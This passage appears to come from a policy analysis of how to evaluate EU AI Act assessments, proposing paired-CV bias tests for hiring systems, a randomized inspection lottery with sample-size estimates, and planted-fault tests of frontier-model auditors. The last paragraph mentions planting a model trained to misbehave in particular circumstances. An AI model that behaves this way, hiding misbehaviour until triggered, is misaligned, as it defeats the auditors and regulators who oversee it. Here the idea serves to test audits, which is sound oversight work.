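| A register of systems and versions, with the date and route of assessment | To sort systems into groups |
| Number of applications each system handles per month | To turn failures into rates |
| Failures measured in the same way for every system by someone other than the provider | To avoid detection bias |
| Dates and descriptions of updates, including changes of the underlying model | To connect a failure with the right version |
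| Provider's size, the system's age and test results from before the rules | To compare similar systems |
| Faults that the assessment found and the provider corrected | To see what the check itself achieved |

The EU will have a database of high-risk systems, which will provide part of the first item. The database will not record how much each system is used, and exempt older systems need not register, so the regulator would have to find those older systems through employers.

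The regulator could send each hiring system 300 pairs of invented applications through the accounts of cooperating employers. This would measure failure better than complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The two applications in a pair would be identical except for a name that suggests a man or a woman. A system would fail if the success rates for the two groups differed by more than 5 percentage points. If a fair system treated the two applications differently in one pair in ten for unrelated reasons, it would fail by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The applications would arrive in the same way as real ones, making the test harder to detect, though the invented CVs would have to be realistic and varied.

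The rounds of testing would start in 2027, before the rules apply. The regulator could then compare exempt systems with newly assessed ones, but this would be weak evidence of the effect of assessment. The two groups might also differ because newer systems use newer models, or because some providers will hurry to launch before December 2027 to gain the exemption.

A lottery would better answer a narrower question, whether an outside check adds anything to self-declaration. Authorities could choose half of the newly registered hiring systems at random for a thorough inspection in 2028, at public expense, and repeat the test on all the systems, inspected or not, in 2029 and 2030. They should compare all the selected systems with all the others, counting any that inspectors failed to reach as selected. If 10 percent of uninspected systems fail and inspection halves that rate, the study needs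 about 435 systems in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If inspection prevents only a quarter of the failures, it needs about 2,000 in each group. Comparing the size of each system's preference, as well as whether it passes, would help to detect smaller effects.

Under the Act, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the areas where providers now assess themselves, and it must consider how effectively internal control prevents or reduces risks. The result of such a study would directly inform that decision. Without it, the Commission will have to judge the effectiveness of internal control mostly from incident reports that providers file about their own systems.

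The same method would fail for frontier models because there are too few developers. Suppose ten large developers operate for three years without a critical safety incident. Those 30 developer-years would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that developers average fewer than about one incident each every ten years, which could still mean one a year across the industry. All ten would also be subject to the audit, so there would be no comparison group.

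A regulator could learn more about audits of frontier developers by testing the auditors. With a developer's cooperation, it could plant faults in the material an auditor examines, such as a missing safety test, an altered result, or a test model trained to misbehave in particular circumstances. If auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. This would show whether a clean report means that an auditor would probably have noticed a problem, though not how many disasters the audits prevent. The planted faults would need to change every year and be as well hidden as real ones.
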